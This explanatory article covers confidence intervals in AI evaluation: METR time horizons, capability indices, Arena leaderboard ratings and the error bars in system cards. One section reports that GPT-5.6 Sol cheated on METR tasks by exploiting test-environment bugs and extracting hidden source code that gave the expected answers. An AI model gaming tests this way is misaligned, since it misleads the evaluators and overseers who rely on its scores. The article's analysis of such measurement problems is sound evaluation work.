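METR uses a bootstrap with several levels, because its results are clustered both by task and by family, a group of similar tasks. According to *AI Doubling Rate*, which reproduces METR's trend chart, the chart's 95% band comes from a hierarchical bootstrap over task families, tasks and attempts. For a single model, the method works like this:

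1. Draw task families at random with replacement, until the new sample has as many families as the original suite. Some families will appear twice and others not at all.
2. Within each family drawn, draw tasks with replacement.
3. For each task drawn, draw attempts with replacement.
4. Fit the logistic curve to the new data and record its 50% point.
5. Repeat the first four steps many times. The middle 95% of the recorded horizons is the interval.

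The first two levels matter most. METR found that GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third of the tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and 3 hours, always failed at about a third and had mixed results on the rest. Most of the variance was therefore between tasks.

Because the bootstrap draws new tasks as well as new attempts, the interval is the counterpart of one for generalized accuracy.

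### Why the upper end is so far away

The table shows intervals for two models from 2026. The figures for Claude Opus 4.6 come from *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, which Cotra (2026) wrote after joining METR. Those for GPT-5.6 Sol come from the evaluation METR (2026) published in June. The last two columns show how many times smaller the lower end is than the estimate, and how many times larger the upper end is.

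| Model | 50% horizon | 95% interval | Lower end | Upper end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | about 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours | 2.3 times smaller | 5.5 times larger |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, cheating counted as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours | 2.3 times smaller | 3.5 times larger |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, cheating attempts discarded | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours | 5.5 times smaller | 161 times larger |

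The intervals in the table are lopsided partly because METR fits the curve to the logarithm of task length, so errors multiply the horizon instead of adding to it. An error of a factor of two turns an estimate of 10 hours into 5 or 20, which is 5 hours below the estimate or 10 above. But the intervals are lopsided even when measured as multiples of the estimate.

The rest comes mainly from the slope. Suppose a model succeeds at 73% of 8-hour tasks and the suite has hardly any longer ones. To find the 50% point, the fit has to extend the curve beyond the data. With a slope of 0.6, the curve reaches 50% at 25 hours. A slope of 0.8 gives 19 hours, 0.4 gives 45 and 0.2 gives 256, so equal errors in the slope have unequal effects. The model's successes on shorter tasks limit how low the horizon can plausibly be, but without enough failures on longer tasks, the data barely constrain how high it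 can be.

The interval also widens as a model approaches a perfect score, even if the slope is known exactly. Take 30 unrelated tasks of 8 hours each, one attempt per task and a slope of 0.6. Converting the Wilson interval for the success rate into hours gives:

| Tasks solved | 50% horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 15 of 30 | 8 hours | 3.6 to 18 hours |
| 27 of 30 | 101 hours | 27 to 374 hours |
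| 30 of 30 | no finite estimate | 86 hours to no upper limit |

When a model's success rate is near 100%, one more success or failure changes its estimated time horizon a lot. If the model solves every task, the results show that its horizon is long but can't determine how long.

In January 2026, METR (2026) enlarged its suite from 170 tasks to 228 and raised the number that take a person at least 8 hours from 14 to 31. The upper end of the confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.5 fell from 4.4 times the estimate to 2.3 times. Within a few months, the interval for Opus 4.6 had an upper end 5.5 times the estimate. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) already described the enlarged suite as nearly saturated.

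Only five of the 228 tasks take 16 hours or more, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests more than any model before it*, and METR warns that this suite's measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. The upper end of the confidence interval in the first table, 11,400 hours or almost six years of full-time work, is an extrapolation from tasks that all take less than 30 hours. It is better read as "no useful upper limit" than as a task length the model might manage.

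### GPT-5.6 Sol: 11 hours or more than 270

The range of 11.3 to 270 hours reported for GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon is not a confidence interval, because the two figures are point estimates from the same attempts, scored in different ways.

METR detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any public model it had tested with the same type of agent harness. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task forbids. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer. The model's estimated time horizon is 11.3 hours if cheating attempts count as failures, which is METR's standard method, and more than 270 hours if they count as successes.

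The sampling interval for the standard method is 5 to 40 hours, so the change in scoring moves the estimate far outside it. The bootstrap can't account for such a change, because it resamples attempts that reviewers have already marked as successes or failures. If the marking rule is wrong, every resample has the same error.

Discarding the cheating attempts removes all the data for several of the long tasks that are most informative about the horizon, which is why the third estimate, 71 hours, has such an extreme interval. Discarding also assumes that, without cheating, the model would have done about as well on those attempts as on the rest, although it may have cheated where it was stuck.

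METR does not consider any of the three numbers a robust measurement. It judged from other benchmark scores and the long-term trend that the model was not far beyond the best existing models. A reader who needs one figure can use 11.3 hours with its interval, which is the most comparable with METR's other results because it follows the same rule, but should include a note about the cheating.

The table also doesn't show whether GPT-5.6 Sol or Claude Opus 4.6 has the longer horizon. A proper comparison would use the same resampled tasks for both models, calculate the ratio of their horizons each time and take the middle 95% of the ratios. This is equivalent to a paired difference, and anyone with both models' results on each task can calculate it. METR publishes raw data and analysis code on its time-horizon page.

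### Uncertainty that the bootstrap leaves out

METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) estimates that the choice of tasks often makes time horizons uncertain by a factor of two in either direction. The published intervals include this uncertainty, but not the other sources of error that the paper lists.

The shape of the curve is one source of error. A logistic fit is very sensitive to how well a model does on very easy tasks. A few unexpected failures there make the slope shallower, which lowers the 80% horizon but raises the 50% horizon, the headline measure. For a strong model, the increase can be hours. Resampling doesn't correct this, because each resample is fitted with the same type of curve.

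In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) replaced the straight-line relationship between task difficulty and the logarithm of human time with a flexible one. Using 228 tasks and 26 models, he found that tasks that take humans 30 minutes are hardly more difficult for AI than tasks that take 2 minutes. Raising a model's time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. His estimates also predicted held-out results better.

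Another source of error is the human times, which the standard analysis treats as exact. METR had measured times for only 5 of the 31 tasks of 8 hours or more. A reanalysis, *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), found that including the uncertainty in human times widened the intervals by 14%. Accounting for people's failed attempts, which METR's averages leave out, raised the horizons by 28% to 47%.

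Noise in the human times also biases the horizon. If METR labels some short tasks as long and some long tasks as short, success seems to depend less on length, and the fitted slope becomes too shallow. According to an unofficial summary of METR's note *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results*, correcting for this would lower the 50% horizons of leading models by roughly 30%, though the reduction could be anywhere from 0% to 60%. ErnestScribbler's adjustment for failed attempts changes the estimates in the opposite direction. Reasonable changes to the statistical model generally leave the estimates within the published intervals, according to the same summary, but mostly because the intervals are so wide.

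The trend in time horizons is more certain than any single model's horizon. If every human time were 30% too long, every model's horizon would be too long by the same factor, and the doubling time would not change. ErnestScribbler found that doubling times changed by less than 10% in every variation he tried. He could not test for one possible bias, that METR gave harder tasks to stronger people. A percentage error that grows with task length would change the doubling time.

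METR has since added much longer tasks, in an update published on 20 November (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*). Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, cites a report that GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, but gives no interval. He also says that most human times in the new suite are estimates. Longer tasks make the suite less saturated, but errors in their estimated lengths directly affect the measured horizon. A bootstrap over tasks doesn't measure any tendency to estimate those lengths too high or too low.

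### The Epoch Capabilities Index and developers' versions

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), from Epoch AI, combines models' scores on many benchmarks into one scale. It relies on a similar curve, but the difficulty of each benchmark comes from the models' own scores instead of human times:

Expected score = 1 / ( 1 + e^( −α_b × (C_m − D_b) ) )

C_m is the capability of model m, D_b is the difficulty of benchmark b, and α_b is how steeply scores on that benchmark rise with capability. The fit estimates all three together, so new results can change the capability estimates of older models.

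Saturation has the same effect here as on a time horizon. If the difficulty and slope of a benchmark with n right-or-wrong questions were known, the standard error of the capability estimated from a score p would be

SE(C) = 1 / ( α_b × √( n × p(1 − p) ) )

With 200 questions, the standard error of the capability estimate is about two and a half times as large at a score of 96% as at 50%, even though the standard error of the score itself is smaller at 96%.

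The confidence interval on a capability index depends on what the analyst resamples. Resampling questions accounts for the noise within each benchmark but not for the choice of benchmarks, which can matter more. Suppose a model's index is 148, 150, 151, 153 and 158 when estimated separately from five benchmarks. The average is 152, and treating the benchmarks as a random sample gives a 95% interval of 4.7 points either side. Without the last benchmark, the average would be 150.5. Even thousands of questions per benchmark would not remove the disagreement between benchmarks.

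Unlike a plain average, a fitted index can be calculated when some scores are missing. Two models' values may then be based on different benchmarks, so the error from the choice of benchmarks no longer cancels out when a reader compares the models. If developers tend to publish only their better results, a bootstrap of the published scores will reproduce that bias. The bootstrap will also leave out errors from assuming that one number can describe a model's ability, which matters most for models that are strong in one field and weak in another.

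Anthropic and OpenAI use versions of Epoch AI's index in their system cards. A version with different benchmarks or models has its own estimates of difficulty, so an interval from Epoch AI's index does not apply to a developer's version, and the two scores are not directly comparable. To repeat the bootstrap, an outsider would need the full table of scores behind the developer's fit, including any from internal benchmarks and unreleased models.

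## Confidence intervals on arena ratings

Arena leaderboards also fit a curve, but to people's votes instead of benchmark scores. On the best-known one, a user types a question, reads answers from two anonymous models and votes for the better one before the site reveals the models' names. Academic researchers opened the site in 2023 as Chatbot Arena. It later became a company called LMArena, now called Arena.

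### How votes become ratings

Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Chatbot Arena*, describe the method. It uses the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952 and gives each competitor a single number for its strength. The chance that A beats B depends only on the gap between their numbers. On Arena's scale, which follows the one used in chess, the formula is

P(A beats B) = 1 / ( 1 + 10^( (R_B − R_A) / 400 ) )

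where R_A and R_B are the two ratings. On 22 November 2026, Arena (2026) ranked Gemini 4 Carbon first on its text leaderboard with a rating of 1,527 and Gemini 4 Argon second with 1,520. A 7-point gap gives 1/(1 + 10^(−7/400)), or 51.0%, so Carbon should win about 51 of every 100 votes between them. A gap of 100 points corresponds to 64%, and one of 400 points to 91%.

Fitting reverses this calculation and estimates the rating gaps from the votes. If A wins 60 of 100 votes against B, the best estimate of the gap is 400 × log₁₀(60/40), or about 70 points, with a 95% interval of 1 to 140. With many models, the software finds the set of ratings that makes the recorded votes most probable. Votes between B and C also help to estimate A's rating, so the leaderboard can rank two models that were never compared directly. Only the gaps are meaningful, because adding 100 points to every rating would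 leave the predictions unchanged.

### From resampling to a formula

The site originally used the Elo system from chess, which adjusts two ratings after every vote, so the results depend on the order of the votes. LMSYS, the research group that then ran the site, announced in *Chatbot Arena* (2023) that it was switching to the Bradley-Terry model, which it said gave more stable ratings and more precise intervals. *Statistical Extensions of the Bradley-Terry and Elo Models* (Angelopoulos, Chiang and Patil, 2024) explains that ratings updated vote by vote never settle on the true values, whereas a fit to all the votes at once does, if true values exist.

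The operators calculated the intervals with a bootstrap, refitting the ratings to resampled votes. *VisionArena* (2024), which covers conversations about images, used 100 resamples. That is few for a 95% interval, because each end depends on the two or three most extreme results. Repeating the bootstrap would typically move the ends by about 14% of the interval's half-width.

Chiang and colleagues also tried a formula known as the sandwich estimator:

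Cov(R) = A⁻¹ B A⁻¹

The matrix A measures how quickly the fit worsens as the ratings move away from their best-fitting values, and B measures how much the actual votes scatter around the predictions. The standard errors are the square roots of the diagonal entries of the covariance matrix. The formula remains valid in large samples even if the Bradley-Terry model is only an approximation, for example because model X tends to beat Y, Y tends to beat Z, and Z tends to beat X.

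Chiang and colleagues chose the sandwich intervals in 2024 because they were narrower in large samples. The public leaderboard apparently used the bootstrap until July 2025, when Arena replaced it with a closed-form formula of this kind, according to its *Leaderboard Changelog*. The two methods gave nearly the same intervals, but the formula was much faster. At the same time, Arena began to give more weight to votes between pairs of models that are rarely compared, which widened the intervals and produced more ties. LMArena later released the code as a free package, Arena-Rank.

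Readers can check the width of an interval from the number of votes. If a model's opponents are about as strong as it is, the standard error of its rating is roughly 347/√n points for n votes, and the 95% interval extends about 680/√n points on either side of the rating. For 4,273 votes this gives 10.4 points, and Arena reports 10. For 20,779 votes it gives 4.7, and Arena reports 5. For models with many votes, the reported intervals are somewhat wider than this formula predicts (3 points instead of 2.3 for 84,375 votes), probably because of the reweighting and the uncertainty in the opponents' ratings.

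### From intervals to ranks

A model's rank depends on every other model's rating, so it has its own uncertainty. The rule that Chiang and colleagues published gives each model the rank

1 + the number of models whose lower end is above this model's upper end

Several models could therefore share first place. In November 2025, Arena replaced the shared ranks with two figures. The raw rank simply follows the ratings, with no ties. The rank spread runs from the best rank, which uses the rule above, to the worst:

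1 + the number of other models whose upper end is above this model's lower end

The table shows the top of the text leaderboard shortly before Gemini 4 Neon entered in third place.

| Raw rank | Model | Rating | Votes | Rank spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Gemini 4 Carbon | 1526 ± 10 | 4,273 | 1–3 |
| 2 | Gemini 4 Argon | 1522 ± 5 | 20,779 | 1–3 |
| 3 | Muse Wonder | 1511 ± 6 | 12,696 | 1–8 |
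| 4 | Claude Opus 5.5 | 1507 ± 6 | 15,793 | 3–10 |
| 5 | Claude Fable 5 | 1504 ± 4 | 45,469 | 3–10 |
| 6 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 1503 ± 3 | 84,375 | 3–11 |
| 7 | Claude Fable 5.1 | 1502 ± 5 | 20,511 | 3–14 |
| 8 | Claude Opus 4.7 | 1501 ± 4 | 64,260 | 3–14 |

The votes are enough to place both Gemini models above all five Claude models, but not to rank the models within either group. Muse Wonder's rank spread includes first place because its interval just touches those of the Gemini models. As with benchmark scores, requiring intervals not to overlap is too strict a test for a difference. If the errors are roughly independent, Argon's lead over Muse Wonder is 11 ± 7.8 points and Carbon's is 15 ± 11.7. Neither interval includes zero, so Muse Wonder probably belongs in third place.

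Arena calls two models tied if their rank spreads overlap, which is an even stricter standard for telling models apart. It counts Gemini 4 Carbon (1–3) and Claude Opus 5.5 (3–10) as tied because both spreads include rank 3, although their confidence intervals are 3 points apart.

The rank spreads can also be too narrow. To guarantee with 95% confidence that every model's true rank lies within its spread, the rating intervals must have a 95% chance of all containing the true ratings at once. Chiang and colleagues calculated wider intervals to achieve this, but also reported the ordinary ones because the correction is so conservative. The widths on the current leaderboard match ordinary 95% intervals. With 427 models, about 21 such intervals should miss the true rating. A simple correction for 427 comparisons would nearly double the widths.

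Intervals are much wider on leaderboards with fewer votes. In one of Arena's narrower categories, the leader has 1,022 votes and an interval of ±19 points, and any of the top eight models could be first.

Even a clear lead can be small in practice. The 25-point gap between first and eighth place in the table means Gemini 4 Carbon should beat Claude Opus 4.7 in about 54 of 100 votes.

### Voters, style and ties

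The intervals show how much the ratings would vary with another sample of votes from similar people asking similar questions, but not whether those votes reflect anyone else's needs. Chiang and colleagues expected most voters to be hobbyists and researchers, and warned that questions typed into a chat site may differ from those asked in professional use.

Graduate students, serving as experts, also judged a sample of battles again and checked the facts. In battles between GPT-4 Turbo and Llama 2 13B, the site's users preferred GPT-4 Turbo 81.2% of the time, while the two experts preferred it 89.4% and 86.9% of the time. These rates correspond to rating gaps of about 254, 370 and 329 points. The sample was small, so each figure is uncertain, but the difference between users and experts is far larger than the intervals on today's leaderboard.

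An answer's presentation also affects votes. LMSYS (2024) introduced "style control", which adds the length of an answer and counts of its headers, bold phrases and list items to the regression. The fit estimates how much these features attract votes and removes their effect from the ratings. A rating with style control measures something different from one without it, and each has its own interval.

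Leaving out tied votes also changes the ratings and their intervals. On a version of the text leaderboard that excludes them, Arena gives Gemini 4 Carbon 1550 ± 13 instead of 1526 ± 10. The gap between first and fifth place grows from 22 points to 27, but the order of the top five stays the same.

Adding a new kind of vote can narrow a rating's confidence interval but also change what the rating measures. In May 2026, Arena began to count votes from ordinary one-model chats that it had turned into battles partway through. Arena said these votes would tighten the intervals, but they also come with longer and harder questions and more coding. It found two new biases in these votes, which favoured the answer on the left and models from the same company as the one used earlier in the chat. Arena now corrects for both when it fits the ratings.

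The published formula also treats votes as independent, although the first 243,329 votes came from only 90,051 users. A tenth vote from someone who always prefers long answers adds less information than a vote from a new user. Chiang and colleagues tested their intervals on simulated votes and found coverage close to the intended level, but the simulation had no repeat voters.

### Private testing and *The Leaderboard Illusion*

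In April 2025, Singh and colleagues published *The Leaderboard Illusion*, a critique of the site. Willison (2025) lists their institutions as Cohere Labs, AI2, Princeton, Stanford and the universities of Waterloo and Washington. Both sides had a stake in the dispute. Cohere's models compete on the leaderboard, and according to Arena's *FAQ*, Arena sells evaluations to companies, including AI developers.

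Singh and colleagues examined about two million battles from January 2024 to April 2025, involving 243 models from 42 providers. They objected mainly that some developers could test many private variants of a model and publish only the best result. They counted 27 private variants from Meta before the release of Llama 4.

Publishing only the best-rated of several variants invalidates an ordinary confidence interval. Suppose a developer submits k equally good variants and keeps the one with the highest rating. That rating is usually too high by chance. The table shows how far it exceeds the variant's true rating on average, and how often its 95% interval contains the true rating, if each variant has about 3,000 votes and a standard error of 5.6 points.

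| Variants tested | Average gain from luck | Interval contains the true rating |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 points | 95% |
| 10 | 9 points | 78% |
| 27 | 11 points | 50% |
| 50 | 13 points | 28% |

In its reply, Arena estimated a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, close to the figure in the last row. It rejected the critics' figure of 100 points or more, which came from a simulation with an arbitrarily chosen spread between variants. Arena was right that a gain of 100 points from luck alone is implausible. But its own estimate is as large as the half-width of the interval at 3,000 votes, and would have been enough to move a model up several places.

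Arena also argued that the bias soon disappears as new votes arrive. If the first 3,000 votes overstate a rating by 11 points and the model then collects another 17,000, the remaining bias is under 2 points, while the interval is about ±5 points. The bias therefore mainly affects launch-day rankings, which are the ones developers advertise. If the variants differ in quality, part of the winner's lead is also real. Arena considers it good to help developers find their best model.

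The two sides also disagreed about an experiment in which the critics submitted the same model twice under different names. The copies received ratings of 1069 and 1054, which the critics presented as substantially different. Arena pointed out that they had left out the intervals, about ±27 and ±20 points. The difference is 15 ± 34 points, so it is compatible with chance. But noise of this size also supports the critics' main argument, since a developer who kept the higher-rated of two identical copies would gain about 7 points on average.

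Arena replied to the criticism about fairness that its policy on unreleased models had been public since March 2024 and that any developer could submit variants. It had tested nine for Cohere since January 2025, more than for OpenAI or xAI. It promised to mark a model's rating as provisional until the model had 2,000 new votes, if its developer had tested more than ten variants in parallel. The "preliminary" label it introduced in September 2025 applies more widely, to any model first tested anonymously, but has no fixed vote threshold. The current policy, Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, still lets developers test several variants and withdraw them, and does not commit Arena to publishing how many they tried. Without that number, readers cannot correct a preliminary rating for selection.

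### Unequal numbers of battles

Singh and colleagues also estimated that Google had received 19.2% of all the data from the arena and OpenAI 20.4%, while 83 open-weight models together had received 29.7%. More battles mean narrower intervals, but the critics were more concerned that developers could train on the conversations. When they added arena data to a model's training, its result on Arena-Hard improved by up to 112%. Arena objected that this benchmark uses a fixed set of 500 questions and a language model as the judge, not human votes. The experiment shows that arena data help on similar questions, but not how much they would raise a model's arena rating.

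Arena also disputed the critics' claim that open-source models made up only 8.8% of the leaderboard. It counted 40.9%, because it included models such as Llama and Gemma, whose weights are public. It acknowledged that it showed the best models more often, to give users a better experience. The April version of Arena's policy, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026), mentioned extra sampling of new and leading models. The current version drops that example but still allows adjustments for "overall user experience".

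According to the policy, reweighting keeps the ratings unbiased however often each model appears. It does correct for how often different models are paired, but it cannot make up for votes that users never cast, such as votes on this year's questions for a model that Arena retired in 2024. Singh and colleagues found that 205 of the 243 models had quietly stopped appearing in battles, although the official list of retired models included only 47. Arena promised to mark retired models clearly, and its policy now refers to a public list of all of them.

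### Two votes that changed the leader

*Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings* (2025) examines how few votes someone would have to remove to change the model rankings. In one set of Chatbot Arena data, removing two votes (0.003% of the total) changed the top-ranked model from GPT-4-1106-preview to GPT-4-0125-preview.

In both votes, GPT-4-0125-preview lost on a programming question to a much weaker model, Vicuna-13B in one and StripedHyena-Nous-7B in the other. Such votes have the most influence because they are furthest from the predicted result. If the fit gives a model a 90% chance of winning, a defeat is 0.9 below expectation, compared with 0.5 for a defeat by an equal. Even so, removing one such defeat would raise the rating of a model with 5,000 votes by only about 0.15 points, so the two GPT-4 versions must have been almost exactly level.

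The finding is less alarming than it sounds, because anyone who checked the confidence intervals would already have considered the two models tied. The study deliberately selects the most influential votes, whereas a confidence interval describes random variation, and removing two votes at random would hardly ever change the leader. Still, the result shows that a raw rank can depend on a couple of careless or dishonest votes when ratings are close.

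Arena's log contains no direct reply to the study. In September 2025, the month after the study appeared, Arena began removing votes from users with statistically anomalous voting patterns. Such a filter can catch someone who votes at random many times, but not an ordinary user who casts one odd vote. An early version by Chiang and colleagues flagged 14 of 50 test users, 13 of them correctly, and missed 12 others it should have flagged. The rank spread, which Arena added in November 2025, protects readers better because it shows near-ties next to the raw rank.

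### Arenas with models as judges

Some arenas replace the voters with language models. For GDPval-AA, which covers office work, Artificial Analysis has each model complete 220 tasks once. One of three judge models then compares two submissions for the same task, and later rounds focus on pairs of models with similar ratings. Artificial Analysis fits a Bradley-Terry model, counts a tie as half a win for each model and calculates 95% intervals with the sandwich estimator.

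Artificial Analysis' *GDPval-AA v2.1 Benchmark* gives an interval for every rating in its table, but the sentence introducing the results gives the ratings without them. Claude Opus 5.5 leads with 1866 ± 26, ahead of Muse Wonder Full with 1857 ± 25 and Kimi K3.1 Pro with 1856 ± 27. Claude Opus 5.5's interval overlaps those of the next five entries. Qwen4 Max, in seventh place with 1809 ± 24, is the first that is clearly behind.

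These intervals probably understate the uncertainty more than Arena's do. By the rule of 680/√n, a width of 26 points suggests about 700 comparisons per model, or about three for each submission. A poor submission will tend to lose all three, so the comparisons are not independent. A correlation of 0.3 between comparisons of the same submission would widen the interval from 26 points to about 33. Artificial Analysis does not say whether it clusters by task. Without clustering, extra comparisons of the same 220 submissions would make the interval misleadingly narrow, as pooled trials do.

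The interval also doesn't account for errors that the judges share. Using three judges from different companies reduces the effect of a judge favouring models related to it, but all three may still prefer longer or more polished documents. For AA-Briefcase, which has a similar panel, Artificial Analysis adds a term for the quality of the judgments to the Bradley-Terry model. The term accounts for judges who sometimes pick the worse submission at random, but not for a preference they all share.

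Other model-judged rankings use the older bootstrap. *Constructing Domain-Specific Evaluation Sets for LLM-as-a-judge* (2024) compares each model with GPT-4o and calculates 95% intervals from 100 resamples. Since July 2026, Arena has also offered AutoEvals, which rank models without new human votes, according to its *Product Changelog*. They use reward models, which predict people's preferences from millions of earlier votes. Resampling these predictions would measure the noise from the choice of questions, but measuring the reward models' own errors would require new human votes on the same answers.

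## Where developers' system cards and launch posts give error bars and where they do not

A system card is a developer's report on a model's safety and capability tests, published at the model's release. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model with different safeguards, appeared on 1 September 2026. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) followed two days later. Both companies now give 95% confidence intervals for some results, whereas their main benchmark tables of 2023 and early 2024 had none. But the numbers readers are most likely to quote, such as headline scores and scores against safety thresholds, are still mostly given without intervals.

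| Card | Result | Sample | Uncertainty given |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Summary table of capabilities | Mostly five trials per task | None |
| Anthropic | Welfare scores from the behavioural audit | About 4,150 investigations per model | 95% bootstrap interval |
| Anthropic | Mood of the model's replies to users | About 20,000 conversations per model and product | 95% interval |
| Anthropic | Charts for document, chart-reading, design and health tests | 100 to 5,000 tasks, five trials | 95% interval |
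| Anthropic | Teams of agents on ProgramBench | 166 tasks | 95% band from the variance between tasks |
| OpenAI | Fixed set of jailbreak prompts | Roughly 350 to 400 per category, judging by the intervals | 95% interval in brackets |
| OpenAI | Deliberate underperformance | 400 questions or 50 tasks, three trials | 95% Wilson interval |
| OpenAI | Health benchmarks | 525 and 5,000 conversations in the two main sets | None |
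| OpenAI | Biology scores against risk thresholds | 60 to 322 questions | None in the text |

Developers do not always report error bars where they matter most. In Anthropic's behavioural audit, AI investigators probe the model in test scenarios, and each investigation produces scores from 1 to 10. Mythos 5.1 averaged 6.83 for apparent wellbeing and Claude Opus 5 averaged 7.15. If single scores had a standard deviation of 2 points, the interval for each average would be about ±0.06 points. Anthropic used every scenario twice, with different investigators, which would widen the interval to ±0.09 points if the two always agreed. The 0.32-point gap between the models is far larger in either case. Capability tests with only 100 or so tasks have much more sampling error, but many have no error bars.

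### Fourteen rows without an interval

Anthropic's summary table compares up to four models in each of its 14 rows and puts the best score in bold. The table gives no standard errors, though the text later gives them for two of the rows, both from the Terminal-Bench family.

Readers can roughly estimate the missing error bars. The estimates here assume that two thirds of the variance is between tasks and one third within them, that the two models' expected scores have a correlation of 0.5, and that both models had five trials per task. The standard error of the difference is then about √(0.13 × p(1 − p)/n) for benchmark accuracy and √(0.8 × p(1 − p)/n) for generalized accuracy, where p is the average of the two models' scores and n is the number of tasks. The last two columns show the lead that would be significant at the 5% level for each kind of accuracy.

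| Benchmark | Tasks | Fable 5.1 | Fable 5 | Lead (points) | Lead needed, these exact tasks | Lead needed, tasks of this kind |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Pro | 731 | 81.2% | 80% | 1.2 | 1.0 | 2.6 |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | 300 | 89.1% | 86.6% | 2.5 | 1.4 | 3.3 |
| Humanity's Last Exam, no tools | 2,500 | 60.9% | 57.8% | 3.1 | 0.7 | 1.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam, with tools | 2,500 | 65.0% | 63.8% | 1.2 | 0.7 | 1.7 |
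| OSWorld 2.0, every step correct | 108 | 41.7% | 36.1% | 5.6 | 3.4 | 8.2 |

On these assumptions, Fable 5.1 is better than Fable 5 on all five sets of tasks, but only one lead is large enough to show that it is better on tasks of that kind in general. The lead is largest on OSWorld, but OSWorld's 108 tasks are too few to support that conclusion. These results depend on the assumptions, especially the share of variance within questions, and Anthropic could replace the assumptions with real figures from its own results.

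Some differences are too small to mean much under any plausible assumption. On SWE-bench Multilingual, the score in bold is Opus 5's 89.5%, which beats Fable 5.1's by 0.4 points, or just over one problem in 300.

Outside the summary table, Anthropic gives some scores to a hundredth of a point. On ArXivMath, a set of 49 research-level mathematics problems, Mythos 5.1 scored 91.33% without tools and 93.88% with them. With four runs per problem, these are 179 and 184 correct answers out of 196, so the second decimal place comes from the division and adds no information. The 95% interval for generalized accuracy extends between 4 and 8 points either side of the first score, depending on how consistent the model's answers are.

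Results on individual tasks can sometimes replace an interval. FrontierSWE v2 has 34 very long engineering tasks, on which Fable 5.1 averaged 0.57 and Opus 5 averaged 0.52. The averages alone are weak evidence of a difference, since the 95% interval around 0.57 could extend up to 0.17 either side. But Anthropic also reports that Fable 5.1 led on 22 of the 33 tasks where every model had a score, so it must have beaten Opus 5 on at least 22 of them. Two equally good models would produce a split at least that uneven about 8% of the time. This is moderate evidence that Fable 5.1 is better, and stronger evidence than the averages alone.

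### The same result with and without an interval

HealthBench Professional tests clinical skills with 525 conversations that physicians wrote. Anthropic's summary table gives scores of 62.1% for Fable 5.1 and 63.3% for Fable 5 without error bars. Because the grader awards partial credit, readers can calculate only an upper limit on the 95% margin of error from the table, about 4 points either side. To judge whether the 1.2-point gap could be due to chance, they need the chart 32 pages later, which shows the 95% intervals.

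These scores include a penalty for long answers. Without it, Fable 5.1 scores 74.2% and Fable 5 scores 68.9%, which reverses their order. The penalty changes the gap between them by 6.5 points, and the confidence interval doesn't account for this effect.

Anthropic's reporting of error bars also varies within ProgramBench, a test in which a model rebuilds a program from its compiled version and documentation. For teams of agents, Anthropic draws a 95% band, which it says comes from the variance between tasks, so the band is for accuracy on tasks of this kind in general. For single agents on the same 166 tasks, it reports 87.6% for Fable 5.1, 86.3% for Fable 5 and 85.4% for Opus 5, with no range in the text.

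The most inconsistent case is GDPval-AA v2, Artificial Analysis's test of office work. Fable 5.1 is rated 1853 at maximum effort and 1835 at the next setting down. Anthropic describes these ratings as matching "within the confidence interval" but describes both as ahead of Opus 5, which is rated 1824. It therefore treats an 18-point gap as a tie and an 11-point gap as a lead. Artificial Analysis publishes intervals of about 25 points either side for the current version of the test. If the intervals for v2 were similar and the errors independent, even the 29-point gap between Fable 5.1 at maximum effort and Opus 5 would not be statistically significant.

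Anthropic better describes the error from the choice of questions for BenchCAD, a design test that asks a model to write code that reproduces a mechanical part and scores how well the two shapes overlap. Anthropic ran a random 1,000 of the 17,900 files and reports that scores on such subsets have previously come within 0.01 of the score on the full set. With tools, Fable 5.1 scored 0.843 and Opus 5 scored 0.821, a gap of about twice that margin. Most benchmarks can't be checked this way because they have no larger set to compare with.

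OpenAI's card uses a pair of numbers in parentheses after a score to mean two different things. In the jailbreak table, "97.3% (95.6, 98.7)" is a score with its 95% interval. In the HealthBench table, "64.7 (68.2, 3185)" is a score with the parentheses giving the score without the length penalty and the average answer length in characters. The captions explain both uses, but a reader could easily mistake the second for an interval.

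The health table has no intervals. GPT-6 Sol, a cheaper model that OpenAI added to the card later in September, scores 60.8 on HealthBench Professional, 0.3 above GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI reasonably counts this test among those on which performance held steady or improved, but it also reports the "+0.3", a difference far too small to detect with 525 conversations. On 22 September, OpenAI revised GPT-6 Astra's health scores because the first tests were misconfigured, an error that intervals on the original scores would not have revealed.

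### Intervals on jailbreak tests

OpenAI used attacker models to write jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safety training) that defeat its earlier models, then measured how often each new model refused to help. On prompts about high-risk biology, GPT-6 Astra refused 97.3% of the time (95% interval 95.6% to 98.7%) and GPT-5.6 Sol refused 5.8% of the time (95% interval 3.6% to 8.1%).

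The intervals are more useful for bounding the failure rate than for showing that these two models differ, which is clear without them. On the most severe biology prompts, Astra failed 1.8% of the time, and the interval for the true rate on such prompts is 0.5% to 3.2%.

OpenAI does not say how it calculated the intervals in these brackets, but it seems to have used two methods. GPT-6 Sol's interval for high-risk biology extends 4.0 points below its score of 85.8% and only 3.1 points above it. Wilson intervals are uneven in this way because they extend further towards 50%. Astra's interval for severe biology extends 1.4 points below its score and 1.3 above, which looks more like the basic formula or a bootstrap. With about 370 prompts, a Wilson interval would put Astra's failure rate between 0.9% and 3.7%. The difference is small, but it changes the upper limit on the failure rate, which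 is the figure that matters for safety.

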